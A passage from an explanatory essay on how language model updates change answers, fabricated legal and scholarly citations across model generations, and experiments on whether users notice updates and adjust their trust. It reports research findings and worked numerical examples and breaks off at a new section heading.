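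A specialist could also expect a new version's answers to change where her field has changed. In the thyroid study, only some of the chatbots' answers reflected guidelines revised in 2023. A specialist who follows the guidelines would know which questions the revision affected, but she couldn't tell in advance whether a particular version's answers would reflect it.

Other flips are much harder to anticipate. In mathematics, the old version's confidence predicted flips only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.70, and in programming it ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, so for some updates it didn't predict them at all. In one school problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is what she would earn if she taught five classes in total from Monday to Friday.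 Sheng and Lu picked this example to illustrate a flip, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but a teacher who had watched the old model solve similar problems would have had no reason to expect the error.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would identify likely flips after an update. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence worked best. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had got right, it scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on the same kind of scale. Users normally don't know which old answers were right, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities for the same text often helped, but the best comparison varied between updates. No signal worked for every task and every update. The signals also require access to the internals of both models,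 which users of commercial services don't have.

The effect of an update also depends on how a person phrases a request. On the same queries and passages, GPT-5 Mini lost about half of its predecessor's correct relevance judgments with one prompt and about a quarter with the other. The same update could therefore affect two lawyers in one firm quite differently if they ask for summaries in different ways, and a warning from one might not apply to the other.

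Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of old and new versions in the Gemini Flash family to find out why new errors appeared. With UMBRELA, 31% of the errors came from giving too much weight to one detail of a passage, and 14% from reading the grading criteria too strictly. With EXAM, a third came from treating slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18%, the new version reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning, so someone would have to read the reasoning as well as the grade to catch the error. Formatting faults accounted for under 5% of the errors with UMBRELA and none with EXAM, so the objection to the 2023 ChatGPT study explains little here. The researchers checked only 50 of the classifications by hand, and a Gemini model was judging errors made by its own family. Still, a version that has become stricter makes errors in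 a consistent direction, which an expert might learn to recognise after seeing a few.

Some changes are obvious as soon as they happen. *Test Before You Deploy* lists refusals of requests that a model used to accept, and output that other software can no longer read. *RADE* proposes measuring such changes by the probability that two successive versions treat the same request differently, for instance if one answers it and the next declines. This measure misses right answers that have become wrong, because both versions answered. Similarly, a lawyer would notice at once if the new version refused to summarise a lease, but she could easily miss a clause omitted from the summary.

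## Fabricated citations from one model generation to the next

The lawyer looks up every citation because her old model invented cases. Researchers can track this error across successive models more easily than most, because they can usually check in a good database whether a cited work exists. Models have become less likely to invent references since 2023, though not steadily. Over the same years, invented references in published papers and court filings have multiplied.

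### Fabricated, garbled and unsupported citations

Besides fabricated and unsupported citations, models produce garbled ones, which refer to a real work but get a detail wrong, such as the year or an author's name. People garble citations too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* mentions a brief, written before lawyers used language models, that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659. The case is in volume 276 of that series of law reports, not 216, but a reader could still have found it by name.

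Reported error rates often combine invented references with real ones that contain a wrong detail. Suppose a model gives 100 references, of which 20 don't exist and 36 others contain a wrong detail. A headline writer could truthfully say that more than half were wrong, although the model invented only a fifth. Neither figure measures whether the real works support the text.

Liu and colleagues' list of errors in court filings also includes case names paired with another case's volume and page numbers, which a database search can detect. Wrong page references within a case and altered quotations are on the list too, but like unsupported citations, they can be found only by checking the judgment itself.

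One document can contain several of these errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that they had researched with ChatGPT. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated items of case law in their filings, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more invented citations.

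### How a model composes a reference

A real reference shows how a model can produce a false one. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit of biomedical papers, appeared in *The Lancet*, volume 407, pages 1779 to 1781. A model without search would write such a reference piece by piece, choosing something likely to follow what it has already written. The subject suggests a title, and the title suggests authors who work on that subject. The journal and the year largely determine the volume, because *The Lancet* numbers its volumes in order. The page numbers can't be worked out from the other details, so the model has to have memorised them or make them up.

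A model that has rarely or never seen a reference can still fill in every detail plausibly, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' explanation. A model that partly remembers a paper is likely to get some details wrong. If it gets each of five details right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, only 77% of its references will be entirely correct.

Invented references in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, show signs of this process. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched some of the authors named in such references to real researchers, who had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. Prolific authors' names appear in more of the text that models learn from, so models are more likely to produce them.

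Fabricated references usually fit the subject of the paper too. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist, though all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical topic. A specialist who judges a reference by whether it sounds relevant is relying on what models get right most easily.

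A system with search queries a database or search engine and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy a title and volume number instead of guessing them, so it should invent fewer works. But the model still writes the sentence that carries the citation, so it may copy every detail correctly and still misstate what the source found, or cite a judgment for a point that the judge rejected. It can also add references from memory to those the search returned.

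### Measured rates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

In early tests, researchers asked a chatbot for scholarly references and then tried to find the works. The chatbot was usually ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later also on GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues report that experiments from 2023 to 2025 found hallucination rates between 19.9% and 91.4%, depending on the model and the time of the test. For biomedical references, Topaz and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 30–69%. These ranges are too wide to give a single rate for each generation of models, but they show why specialists who tried these chatbots in 2023 quickly learned not to trust their references.

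Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by giving the same legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives the details of the experiment, which used 92 prompts. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the volume and page numbers. The hallucination rate therefore includes fabricated citations and some garbled ones, but no unsupported ones.

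The early GPT-4o models fabricated citations much less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1's rate was 6.57%, significantly higher than that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For someone using free ChatGPT to draft legal documents, the later model was worse on this error. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and paid versions may have done better, so the figure doesn't cover every model lawyers use today.

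GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% is low compared with the early tests but high for a document with many citations. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations, and at that length the chance of at least one hallucinated citation would be 53% if the errors were independent. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so the number of hallucinated citations in a draft can rise even when the rate per citation falls. The cases they cited included less familiar ones, which take longer to verify.

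Legal research tools that search a database before answering are meant to prevent fabricated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* summarises a Stanford study of commercial tools, including some that their makers had marketed as free of hallucinations. The researchers, who had fixed their method in advance, found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An earlier study found that general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time.

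| System | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested from 2023 to 2025 | Giving scholarly references | Hallucinated references | 19.9–91.4% |
| General-purpose models | Answering legal queries | Queries with a hallucination | At least 58% |
| Legal research tools with search | Answering legal queries | Queries with a hallucination | 17–33% |
| GPT-5.1 in free ChatGPT | Drafting legal documents | Citations with no matching case | 6.57% |

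The table's legal-query and GPT-5.1 figures measure different things, so they don't show that free ChatGPT now beats specialised legal tools. The legal-query figures are shares of queries, and they count answers that misdescribe a real case as hallucinated. The GPT-5.1 figure is a share of citations and leaves out misdescribed cases. A tool that retrieves real judgments is unlikely to invent one, so many of its remaining errors are probably misdescriptions, which the GPT-5.1 test did not count.

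A later test found similar weaknesses in systems with access to case law. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, of briefs written by language models. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener. Even the strongest sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases they cited were real. Hicks gives no error rates, and she writes for the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener. But one would expect these mistakes to remain once a model can look up which cases exist.

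Tools made for lawyers have also contributed to faulty filings. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool. About 57 of these listed ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each tool, so the counts don't measure how often each one makes mistakes.

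### Invented references in published research

Researchers have audited the published literature to find out how many invented references are published. Measurements of model output can't show this, because a scientist can delete an invented reference before anyone else sees it.

Topaz and colleagues examined 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of the biomedical archive PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to one article. Software compared each reference with the record under its number, then filters and a language model removed mismatches caused by formatting differences or ordinary slips. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them.

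They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Three reviewers checked a sample of the results and found that 91% of the references the system had called fabricated really were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The researchers didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed, and they couldn't show that language models caused the rise. Paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers for sale, may have contributed, and a few cases showed signs of them.

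Topaz began the audit after an invented reference got into a paper of his own. He told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app inserted the reference while he was using it to help polish the text. Several rounds of peer review missed it before an editor caught it. "I was mortified, because I've been studying AI for the past 15 years", he said. Topaz knew about the problem and could recognise the literature in his own field, but an author who asks an app to improve the prose has less reason to check the references than one who asks it to find some.

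Zhao and colleagues conducted a broader audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, using a different method. They looked for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because the title contains a typing error. The researchers therefore took the share that failed before language models came into wide use as a baseline and estimated

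fabricated share = share unmatched now − share unmatched before.

If 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4%. This method allows for ordinary mistakes but can't identify which references are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated the following shares for August 2025.

| Archive | Main content | Fabricated share of references |
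|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social science, law and humanities preprints | 1.91% |

Assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in these archives for 2025 alone.

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about twenty. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found about one fabricated reference for every 7,700 they checked. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370. Much of the gap is probably because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch one only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Their list of individual fabrications is firmer, but Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer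 to the total. In both audits, fabricated references increased most sharply from mid-2024.

Researchers who work on language models have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and checked suspicious references by hand. According to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which cites their results, 20 papers from 2024 contained hallucinated references, as did 275 from 2025. The number of papers also grew, but the share with such references rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%. Many of these researchers must know how models generate text, so technical knowledge isn't enough to prevent fabricated citations. It may still help, since these researchers may use models more than other scientists do.

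Experience in the field may offer some protection against fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with unmatched references tended to have less experienced last authors, who in many fields are the senior researchers. These authors had 27.4% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers in PubMed Central, and 73.2% fewer on SSRN. Larger teams also had lower rates of unmatched references. Experienced authors may be better at spotting a paper that doesn't exist, but they may also take fewer references from models.

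Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among many real ones, so authors seem to have accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking each one. Reviewers rarely got the fabricated references removed. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

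### Invented cases in court filings

Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, records court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Hicks, writing that month, said more than 800 cases involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involve people representing themselves.

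On October 12, 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 587 (39%) involved a lawyer and 885 (59%) a person without a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026, three years after *Mata v. Avianca* became famous. Large firms have made the same mistake. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports that a bankruptcy motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's highest-earning law firms, contained 42 AI fabrications. The firm wrote to the court about them in April 2026.

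These are counts of decisions, so they don't measure an error rate. An invented case enters the database only if the other side or the judge notices it and the judge then writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings contain an invented case that went unnoticed, or how many lawyers used a model without trouble.

The number of cases worldwide has recently begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert gives 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. It may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin is still finding older decisions. The total grew by 150 between Vaquill's count and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so a decision in September may concern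 a brief from the spring that was written with an even older model.

Invented cases make up only about half of the errors courts have found. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a legal website, analyzed 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% attributed invented words to a real judgment. The last two kinds probably make up a larger share than this, since they are harder to notice.

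### Why published errors can rise while models improve

How can fabricated references have multiplied in print if models are less likely to invent them than they were in 2023? The share of published references that are fabricated depends on three quantities:

published rate = *u* × *f* × *m*,

where *u* is the share of references that authors take from a model, *f* is the share of those that the model has invented, and *m* is the share of the invented ones that nobody checks before publication. A better model lowers only *f*. With illustrative numbers, the published rate can rise even when *f* falls a long way.

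| Per 100,000 references | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from a model | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of these that the model invented | 40% | 5% |
| Invented references | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share of these left unchecked | 10% | 40% |
| Invented references published | 40 | 400 |

The later model is one-eighth as likely to invent a reference, yet ten times as many invented references reach print. If authors had kept checking references as carefully as before, the number would have risen only to 100. The model would have to invent only 0.5% of its references to bring the number back to 40 with authors' later checking habits.

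Better models may cause people to check less, like the specialist in the earlier detection example who saw fewer errors and began to read less closely.

The evidence on language model use fits this account. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models. Subfields with more use had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). But nobody has measured *m* over the same period, so how much careless checking contributed remains a guess.

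The steepest rise in fabricated citations began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when newer models were already replacing those that most often invented references. According to The Decoder, Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days a paper typically takes to go from submission to publication. That accounts for only part of the delay, and preprints, which don't wait for journal review, show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which can assemble references automatically, may explain the delay. If they are right, tools that made each reference more reliable may have increased the number of invented ones in print, because authors accepted far more references without reading them.

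The same formula helps in interpreting the recent fall in court cases. Charlotin attributes the fall to a decline in *f*, which is plausible, but lawyers may also have started checking more after seeing colleagues in trouble, which would lower *m*. The number of cases also depends on how likely it is that someone exposes an invented citation and a judge writes about it. The quarterly counts can't separate these effects, so they don't show that a particular lawyer's model has improved.

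### What remains of the rule that models invent citations

The rule of looking up citations is still sound for a lawyer who drafts with a general-purpose model and no search. At GPT-5.1's rate, at least one citation in 15 doesn't exist or has basic details wrong, which is far short of the 99% reliability she might require for a court filing. She also has reason to keep checking after one good version. A user of free ChatGPT who stopped because the GPT-4o of August 2024 rarely invented citations would have been exposed to more errors with GPT-5.1. Looking up a case takes only about a minute and works the same way with any version.

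The rule is too strict if she takes it to mean that models are useless for finding authorities. A tool that searches a legal database and links to each judgment can point her to a relevant case she would have missed. If she refuses to use it because a chatbot without search invented cases in 2023, she is applying experience with one kind of system to another. She could also waste time by separately confirming that a linked case exists before opening it, since opening it would show both that it exists and what it says.

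Searching for a title to check that a cited work exists has become slightly less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that appear only because other papers cite them and that can't be linked to any real publication. A scientist who searches for such a title will find an entry. Similarly, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the text of a fake case appeared in two legal databases until it was replaced by an image and a disclaimer. To be sure that a work exists, a specialist should find the work itself, not just a mention of it.

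The rule's largest gap is unsupported citations. Suppose an old model gives 100 citations, of which 40 are fabricated and 10 unsupported, while a new version gives 5 fabricated and 12 unsupported. A lawyer who checks only that the cases exist catches 40 of the old model's 50 bad citations, or 80%. The rule is still correct, and she follows it just as carefully with the new version, but she catches only 5 of 17, or 29%, and misses 12 instead of 10. These numbers are invented, but search should change real systems' errors in a similar way.

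She would catch most of those 12 by reading the cited passages. To do that, she would spend less time confirming that cases exist and more time checking what they say and whether a later court has overturned them. This checking still wouldn't reveal the dropped arguments and needless concessions in Harvey's test, because an argument the model left out has no citation to look up.

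## Whether users notice an update and revise their trust

If the new version cites real cases but sometimes misstates them, the lawyer has to start reading the passages it cites. First she has to notice that the model has changed, work out what the change means for her, and learn where the new version goes wrong. People can fail at any of these steps. Most experiments on these steps used lay participants and systems other than language models.

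### Noticing that the model has changed

When nobody announces an update, users can detect it only from the system's output. In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people could do this with face recognition. They recruited 252 people online and showed each person eight portraits from the American Civil War, one at a time. For each portrait, participants searched a ranked list of similar faces for other photographs of the same person. Each list came from one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021. The researchers picked the model at random and didn't tell participants which it was.

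From the second portrait on, participants judged whether the model was the same as for the previous portrait. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, which is no better than chance. A change should have been easy to notice, because the older model returned about 378 faces per search in the researchers' own tests and the newer one about 20, and participants could see the numbers for both portraits side by side while judging.

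| What had happened | Participants thought the model had changed | Participants thought it was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| The model was the same | 61.6% | 38.4% |

Participants said "changed" slightly more often when the model was the same than when it had changed, so their suspicion of a change was not evidence of one. The 57% therefore reflects a general readiness to see change, although Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed.

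The main reason seems to be that participants judged by how accurate each search felt. Neither the number of results nor the response time measurably affected their judgments, even though the researchers slowed some searches by 12 seconds. How accurate a search felt depended largely on whether it found a match. Nearly every search used a different portrait, and the database held no other photograph of some of the people. A disappointing search could therefore result from a different model or just a harder portrait.

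Users of language models have the same difficulty, because they rarely ask exactly the same question twice. If the lawyer gets two poor summaries in a week, the model may have changed or the contracts may have been unusually complicated. Even if she repeats a question, the answer may differ by chance.

Without knowing which model was which, participants gave the newer one an average rating of 33.6 and the older one 18.3, on a scale from −100 to 100. But those averages come from about a thousand searches with each model, and each participant made only eight.

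Suspecting a change also had little effect on participants' behavior. Those who thought the model had changed scrolled through about two more results but didn't examine more faces closely or spend more time. Participants found 62.6% of the available matches with the newer model, up from 56.1%, but about 81% of the matches they claimed were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that if participants had known the model was better, they might have concentrated on its top results and done better.

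The lawyer has an advantage over these participants because she has used her model for six months, while they had used theirs for minutes. But unlike them, she isn't asked after every answer whether the model has changed.

### Deciding what the change means

Even when users know there is a new version, they may not be able to tell how it differs. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, to keep a diary for two weeks. These users knew the older model well, but the site had added the newer one without explaining how it differed. They could press a button to compare both models' results for the same photograph, a feature most users of language models don't have.

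Each user investigated ten photographs. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs and the older one for 27, and chose both for the other 19. Their explanations of the difference conflicted. One believed the newer model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the older one used a wider range of features, from beards to chins. A third suspected the newer model was reading words written on the photographs. A fourth found the newer model faster, although both took the same time and the newer one just returned fewer faces.

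The users were more reliable when they described particular results than when they guessed at how the models worked. One saw that a face the older model had ranked second was missing from the newer model's list, the equivalent of a negative flip. Another saw that the newer model put the right man first when the older one had missed him. Anyone with access to both models could check these observations.

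In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when even an expert can't say why an updated model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She could learn from an explanation of the new diagnosis how the system reaches it now, but not why the system no longer reaches the old one.

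When an update changes a system's diagnosis, the doctor can't assume the new one is right just because it is newer. She already has to weigh the system's diagnosis against her own, and now also against its earlier one. Hatherley expects this to be hardest for people who knew the old version well and relied on it. Some may defer to the new version because they are tired or assume that newer means better. He describes a similar problem when two hospitals update their copies of one system separately. A doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for identical patients on the same day, so what she learns about the system at one hospital may be wrong at the other.

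Hatherley considers the objection that this holds machines to a double standard, since a senior colleague may also give different advice about the same kind of case a year later, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor learning the reasons. He replies that unexplained changes in human advice and guidelines also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment kept changing for no clear reason, which left doctors confused and distrustful. He adds that a doctor can ask her colleague to explain, that minor updates can change a machine's output more drastically than new knowledge changes an expert's advice, and that one system can affect millions of decisions.

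The argument about asking for an explanation is less straightforward for language models, since a chatbot will readily answer when asked why its advice has changed. But unlike a colleague, who can remember at least some of her own reasons, the new version normally has no record of how the old one reached its answer, so it can offer only a plausible guess.

A user may not need to know why the answers changed. If tests show that the new version is more reliable, perhaps the doctor should just rely on it. Hatherley answers that what matters is how well the doctor and the system do together, which can get worse even when the system gets better. He is right, but to prevent this the doctor needs to know where the new errors are, and she could learn that without knowing their cause. Hatherley suggests that users who don't understand the reasons for a change will take longer to adjust. This is plausible,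 but his paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test it.

### Assuming that newer is better

A user who gets no explanation of an update may judge the new version by trying it on something the old one got wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) shows experimentally how this can mislead. In the study, 280 non-experts trained a software agent to play a simple game in which it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves on one board, and the researchers then chose a possible replacement that fitted the corrections. Participants in most groups watched the old and new agents play and decided which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

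One group watched both agents play the board they had just corrected. When the new agent was worse on average across 18 boards, this group made the right choice only 42% of the time. Another group watched the agents on a board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 73% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. But participants may also have seen a real improvement on one board and reasonably concluded that the agent had improved everywhere. That board was unrepresentative because the researchers had selected each new agent to fit corrections made there, which made improvement more likely than on other boards. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved play on the corrected board, compared with 65% across all 18 boards.

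The lawyer would make the same mistake if she asked the new version the question for which the old one had invented a citation, received a real case, and decided that the new version was better at everything. She would be testing it on the question where it was most likely to look better.

It is still sensible to assume at first that an update is an improvement. That assumption was right about two times in three in the game, and in nearly all of Sheng and Lu's comparisons of language models. But users risk error if they also assume that a model that is better overall is at least as good at everything they use it for.

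People can also mistake a change in a model's explanations for a change in its accuracy. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) separated the two in experiments with crowd workers. In one, participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous, with help from a simple classifier that highlighted the two features that most influenced each prediction. For example, it repeatedly classified mushrooms with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills as poisonous and highlighted those features.

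After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. All participants then received the same predictions for the remaining mushrooms, but the explanations differed by group. In one group, the classifier highlighted the same features as the old version would have. In the others, the highlighted features overlapped with the old version's by an average of 60% or 10%. Participants never learned whether a prediction was right, so only the explanations could make one update look different from another.

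In a related experiment, participants predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, a subject on which lay people have more opinions. The update moved the explanations closer to common knowledge about loans for some participants and further from it for others.

Participants noticed the changed explanations in both experiments. In the loan experiment, their stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations agreed more with their existing beliefs and fell when they agreed less. But Wang and Yin found no reliable sign that the changed explanations affected how often participants followed the predictions. This was reasonable, since the groups received identical predictions. A survey of trust alone would therefore have shown a reaction to the update that didn't appear in participants' decisions.

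These participants were also far better at detecting a change than those in the face-recognition study, but they had the advantage of an announcement and a highlighted explanation for every case.

An expert has more prior knowledge than anyone in the loan experiment, so she may react more strongly to a new version's reasoning. If the new version cites the doctrine she would have cited, her trust may rise even if its conclusions are no better. But the experiment tested only lay people's general knowledge, and professional knowledge may also help her see when a familiar argument doesn't fit the case.

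### Relearning where the errors are

Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game to measure how much an update sets back someone who has already learned the old version's errors. Crowd workers played 150 rounds with Marvin, the simulated adviser. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% after that. The researchers compared three kinds of update and a version of the game with no update.

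In one group, Marvin still failed on the same kind of object, but less often overall. In another, it made only a subset of its old errors. For instance, if it had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. In the last group, Marvin made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

The workers' results improved when the update introduced no new errors. When it did introduce them, the workers' scores dropped and then recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors. They still earned less than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate.

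The payoffs help explain why. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Suppose a worker had learned the old pattern perfectly, and all the errors in the incompatible update fell on objects for which she had learned to accept the advice. Her average earnings per round would then be as follows.

| What she does after the update | No new errors | All errors new |
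|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old pattern | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Follows the new pattern | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

Without an update, the user would earn 3.2 cents a round. If the update adds no new errors, she misses only a small gain by failing to notice it. If all the errors are new, she earns 3 cents less than she would have without the update in each round she keeps to the old pattern, and only 0.2 cents more in each round she follows the new one. She therefore needs 15 rounds of following the new pattern to make up for one round of keeping to the old one.

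With 75 rounds left, she would come out ahead only if she abandoned the old pattern within four rounds. By then, she would have had less than an even chance of seeing a single new error. So nobody could realistically have profited from an update that replaced all the old errors with new ones. Over 750 rounds, she could take up to 46 to adjust and still come out ahead. The value of an incompatible update therefore depends on how long people use the new version after adjusting to it. If another update moves the errors again too soon, they may never make up what they lost while adjusting.

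The workers also had unusually good conditions for relearning, because they saw the result of each decision at once and had only a few visible features to consider. Bansal and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A doctor uses a system that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients.

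This doctor may wait a month to find out whether a prediction was right, and sometimes she will never know. If the system predicts that a patient will return, she enrols the patient in a support programme. If the patient then stays well, she can't tell whether the programme worked or the prediction was wrong. She could keep enrolling the wrong patients for a long time without seeing anything that contradicts what she believes about the system.

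### How firmly to hold an old estimate

An update should make a user less sure of her old estimate, even if she has no reason to lower it. In the earlier example, the lawyer estimated 95% accuracy after seeing 57 correct summaries out of 60. If she treats the new version as the same model, her estimate is still based on 60 answers, and by Bayes' rule one bad summary lowers it by only about 1.6 points. If she keeps the estimate at 95% but gives it the weight of just five answers, the same bad summary lowers it by about 16 points, to 79%.

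In that example, the new version got only 47 of 60 summaries right. If the lawyer gave her old record full weight, she would have to check about 26 new summaries and find five or six of them wrong before her estimate of the model's accuracy fell below 90%. If she doesn't know about the update, she has no reason to give the old record less weight. She may also not find any of the errors if she only skims the summaries.

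People's estimates may move even less than this, since participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues moved theirs, on average, only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data and shows that this average combines two reactions. After learning whether the AI system had been right, participants left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule recommends.

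Biswas and colleagues warn that participants may have learned something even when their estimates didn't change. Someone who estimates a system's accuracy at 80%, and gives that estimate the weight of nine earlier answers, should raise it by only 2 points after a right answer. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by so little. The average for changed estimates is also necessarily higher than the overall average, because it excludes the estimates that stayed the same.

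Still, rounding probably doesn't explain everything. Some participants never changed their reported estimate within any of the three tasks, although their feedback was as surprising as everyone else's. Both groups started with an average error of about 30 points relative to the system's true accuracy. By the end of a task, the average error was still 29.5 points among those who never changed their estimate, but had fallen to 21.1 among the others.

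Participants were more likely to change an estimate when the result was further from what they expected, and somewhat more likely to do so in the first three trials of a task than later. The system's accuracy was fixed within each task, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a familiar system changes. But if people settle on an estimate early, as this pattern hints, an unannounced update would come after they had become less responsive to evidence.

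### When distrust lasts too long

A user who has learned to distrust a model may be just as slow to notice that it has improved. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

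Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. Participants could see that the later answers were good, but some still said they distrusted the model. Trust could recover faster under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone began with an estimate of 80% accuracy and gave it as much weight as ten observed answers. Her estimate would rise to 83% after two right answers and fall to 77% after the error. Five more right answers would bring it back to 83%, and it would reach 90% by the end of the experiment.

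Trust is an attitude, however, and may reflect more than expected accuracy. A person can believe the next answer will probably be right and still feel uneasy about a system that has given her a false one. Martell and colleagues suggest that early errors may do irreversible damage to trust, but one set of 20 answers can't show that the damage is irreversible. They also measured ratings of trust, which may not match what people would do with the answers.

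The model in this experiment didn't change, so it isn't clear whether people would judge a new version afresh. If they don't, distrust could last longer in ordinary use, because Martell and colleagues kept showing participants correct answers, whereas a lawyer who has stopped asking for citations never sees that the new version has become better at them. Excessive trust is more likely to be corrected, because a lawyer who trusts the model too much keeps using its answers and may eventually be harmed by a wrong one.

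### Professionals who use successive versions

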